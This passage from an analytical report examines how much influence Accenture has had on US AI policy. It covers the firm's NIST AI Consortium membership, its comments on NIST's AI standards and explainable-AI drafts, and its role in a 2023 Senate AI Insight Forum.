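3. **Contract.** The organisation signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) with NIST. The CRADA must name everyone who will take part, including people who help only informally or temporarily, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Nobody can join the team later until NIST has completed an amendment that names them.
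4. **Contribution.** NIST expects members to supply technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure, and space for meetings. The eleven areas of expertise it lists include governance, deployment and workforce skills, all of which Accenture sells advice on.

The contract makes consortium membership slightly better evidence of involvement than a place on PAI's list. If the 2024 agreement had the same rule about naming employees, Accenture must have named at least one to NIST. But the published rules set no minimum amount of work, so that employee could have done very little.

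### From safety to innovation and adoption

The consortium that Accenture joined had a different purpose from today's. NIST announced it on 2 November 2023, and its work began in January 2024. It was meant to support the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST, and to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. This meant helping to develop guidelines on topics such as red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), tests of what AI systems can do, and watermarks for AI-generated content.

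In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope to include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and described it as part of a broader move away from "safety".

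Six task groups now do the work:

- **Testing and evaluation** prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that private standards bodies can then develop.
- **Risks and validity** builds tools for a NIST programme that assesses the effects of AI.
- **Measurement methods** looks for gaps in the science of evaluating AI.
- **Limits of generative AI** works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive data.
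- **Documentation cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models and systems.
- **Chemical and biological security** restarts a group from the original consortium.

Most of the groups still deal with testing and risk, so the change is smaller than the new name suggests. But the stated purpose is different, so Accenture's decision to join in 2024 does not show how it views the present programme.

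Existing members didn't have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment to their CRADAs. In July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies a lull before then. During part of Accenture's membership, there may therefore have been little for any member to do.

### Accenture's absence from the current list

Accenture is not on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Deloitte, EY, PwC and PAI remain on it, and Infosys, another competitor, is listed although it was not in the first cohort. KPMG appears only in the entry "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)", which is probably two members run together.

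Many other organisations have also dropped off the list, which now has about 190 entries. NIST earlier put the consortium's size at more than 280 organisations. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, the AI company Hugging Face and the bank Wells Fargo were in the first cohort but are no longer listed.

Paperwork likely explains many of the absences, because the drop was large and came soon after NIST asked members to sign a new document. NIST sent the amendment to original members "with active CRADAs", so some agreements, possibly including Accenture's, had presumably ended already. Accenture may also have declined to sign, perhaps because it disliked the new terms or purpose, or it may not have finished the paperwork by October. NIST could also have left Accenture out by mistake, given the garbled KPMG entry.

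Accenture most likely isn't a member now, but its absence doesn't show the reason. At least three of its four competitors in the first cohort stayed, so the new terms can't have been a serious obstacle for consulting firms in general.

### Why outsiders can see so little

The amended CRADA limits what members can tell the public about the consortium. A member can state that it is "collaborating" with NIST to establish a new science of AI measurement, in wording that NIST supplies. The same text includes a notice that NIST doesn't endorse commercial products. Members can share NIST's announcements on social media, but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them.

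The rule usefully makes it harder for a consulting firm to use its membership as an advertisement, but it also prevents a member that has done a lot of work from saying so. If Deloitte had ten people in the task groups and PwC had none, their public statements under the rule would be identical.

NIST gives the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made it unclear what the consortium had been doing since 2024.

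Accenture's CRADA would identify its team, assuming the rule about names applied in 2024. A credit in something the consortium produced, such as a zero draft, would be even better.

### Accenture's advice on AI standards in 2019

The best public evidence of what Accenture has told NIST comes from before the consortium existed. In 2019 NIST asked for information to help it plan the government's role in developing AI standards, and Accenture sent a long response with four main requests:

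- NIST should bring interested parties together to work on technical standards, and should consider doing the same for non-technical guidance.
- NIST should set up a "sandbox", a controlled setting in which companies can try out AI tools, modelled on one run by Britain's financial regulator.
- High-risk uses should have frameworks specific to each industry and based on risk, in addition to general best practices.
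- Nobody should turn standards into a checklist for ethics, or use an assessment to "certify" that a system is fair.

The objection to certification suited Accenture, whose clients would have had to pass the tests, but there was also a serious argument for it. There are many mathematical definitions of fairness, a system can't satisfy all of them at once, and the right choice depends on how the system is used. Accenture wanted assessments to prompt discussion among policymakers, regulators and others affected, and thought a certificate would end that discussion.

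Accenture supported this with a 2018 paper on its Fairness Evaluation Tool by Rumman Chowdhury and three colleagues. The tool's first part looks for variables that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic, as salary or profession can reveal gender. The second measures differences in a model's results between groups and lets the user reduce them. The third evens out false positive rates between groups. In the paper's example of bank loans, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves. It also shows what each adjustment would cost the bank, so that managers as well as data scientists can discuss the choice.

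Chowdhury and colleagues also explained why they rejected counterfactual fairness for the tool. Under that standard, a decision is fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of a different demographic group. Testing this requires a map of cause and effect that most data scientists don't know how to make. This is useful practical knowledge that a consulting firm ought to be able to offer a standards agency. Other pages of the response read more like a sales brochure, describing Accenture's AI platform and its nearly 250 applications.

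NIST later published an AI Risk Management Framework, which fits Accenture's preference for risk-based guidance. This is weak evidence that Accenture influenced NIST, because NIST already had a well-known cybersecurity risk framework to build on.

### Accenture's comments on explainable AI

NISTIR 8312, NIST's report on explainable AI, allows a better test because NIST published a draft, the comments on it and a final version. The August 2020 draft proposed four principles. A system should give reasons for its outputs, people should be able to understand them, they should reflect how the system reached its result, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge.

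Accenture's *Memorandum Regarding NIST’s Draft Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* went through the draft section by section, often line by line. The company's chief strategy officer, Jinsook Han, and chief data scientist, Fernando Lucini, signed the covering letter. NIST lists 54 submissions and dates Accenture's to 15 October 2020.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the final text, differs in several places from the draft's introduction and short definitions, which ComplexDiscovery reprinted in *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020). The table compares eight of Accenture's requests with the final text.

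| Accenture's request | Final report | Did NIST do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't require explanations for trivial decisions, such as song recommendations | Asks for reasons for "outputs" rather than "all outputs", and accepts that some systems may not need explanations | Yes |
| Mention the dispute over whether models that people can understand are less accurate | Gives both sides | Yes |
| Cover the data used to train a system | Counts information about that data as part of explaining a system's "process" | Partly |
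| Define "high-stakes" decisions | Drops the term from the introduction and gives examples, such as medical diagnoses and loans | Partly |
| Put less of the responsibility for public trust on developers, and call on business and government leaders to act | Drops the passage about developers but adds no call to leaders | Partly |
| Rename the principle of "Explanation Accuracy" as "Explanation Quality" | Keeps the old name | No |
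| Add a third reason for a system's low confidence, a model too small or poorly tuned to learn from its data | Still describes two ways to reach the limits of a system's knowledge | No |
| Ask whether an AI system is needed at all | Doesn't raise the question among the principles | No |

The text moved at least some way towards Accenture's position on five of the eight points. Phillips and colleagues wrote that the public comments and a workshop had informed the principles, so it is reasonable to think the comments as a whole had some effect. It is much harder to credit Accenture with any one change.

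Other organizations asked for some of the same things. PwC also commented on the requirement for explanations "in all instances". The engineers' association IEEE (2020) pointed out that explaining every decision might be impractical for a system that makes them very rapidly, such as one that keeps a car in its lane. IEEE also wanted explanations to cover the data used to train and test a system.

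The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is an even more likely source for the dispute about accuracy. Rudin, who is known for arguing that understandable models need not be less accurate, sent comments six weeks before Accenture did, and the final report cites her work for that argument.

Accenture also praised the draft's comparison between explanations from AI systems and those from people, while IEEE wanted NIST to rewrite or delete it. NIST kept a version of the comparison, but it might well have done so without any support.

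The comments are still good evidence that Accenture contributed something. They are specific and technically informed, and they include a suggestion against the company's commercial interest, since a firm that installs AI systems earns less when a client decides it doesn't need one. Accenture made the comments more than three years before it joined the consortium, through a process also open to private individuals.

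### The Senate forum on AI and work

Accenture has also advised Congress. In 2024, it described its new chief responsible AI officer, Arnab Chakraborty, as "a member of the US Senate AI Insight Forum". GovCon Wire's *Arnab Chakraborty Appointed 1st Chief Responsible AI Officer at Accenture* repeated the description.

"Member" makes the role sound more permanent than it probably was. The U.S. Senate held nine of these forums in the autumn of 2023, each on a different topic, with senators moderating discussions among experts. The Accenture statement filed under Chakraborty's name was for the workforce forum on 1 November. "Participant in a Senate forum" would be a safer description.

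In that statement, Accenture (2023) argued that AI would change jobs more than it would eliminate them, and that workers would need retraining. It called for policies that encourage innovation while reducing the biggest risks, for large investment in research and development, for a workforce with the right skills, and for a national data policy. It asked for urgent government action but didn't endorse a particular bill. Requests this broad are almost useless for measuring Accenture's influence, because nearly any later AI policy would match at least one of them.

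Much of the evidence in the statement came from Accenture's own work. To show how language models might affect jobs, the statement cited a report that Accenture had produced with the World Economic Forum, covering more than 19,000 tasks in 867 occupations. Accenture (2023) used the same report in a written statement to the Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions, dated the day before the forum. Accenture thus used its work for one multistakeholder body to advise legislators.

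Accenture also told the senators that it had developed a responsible AI framework before NIST released its own. If so, NIST's guidance can't have prompted Accenture to adopt a framework, though it may have led the company to revise it.
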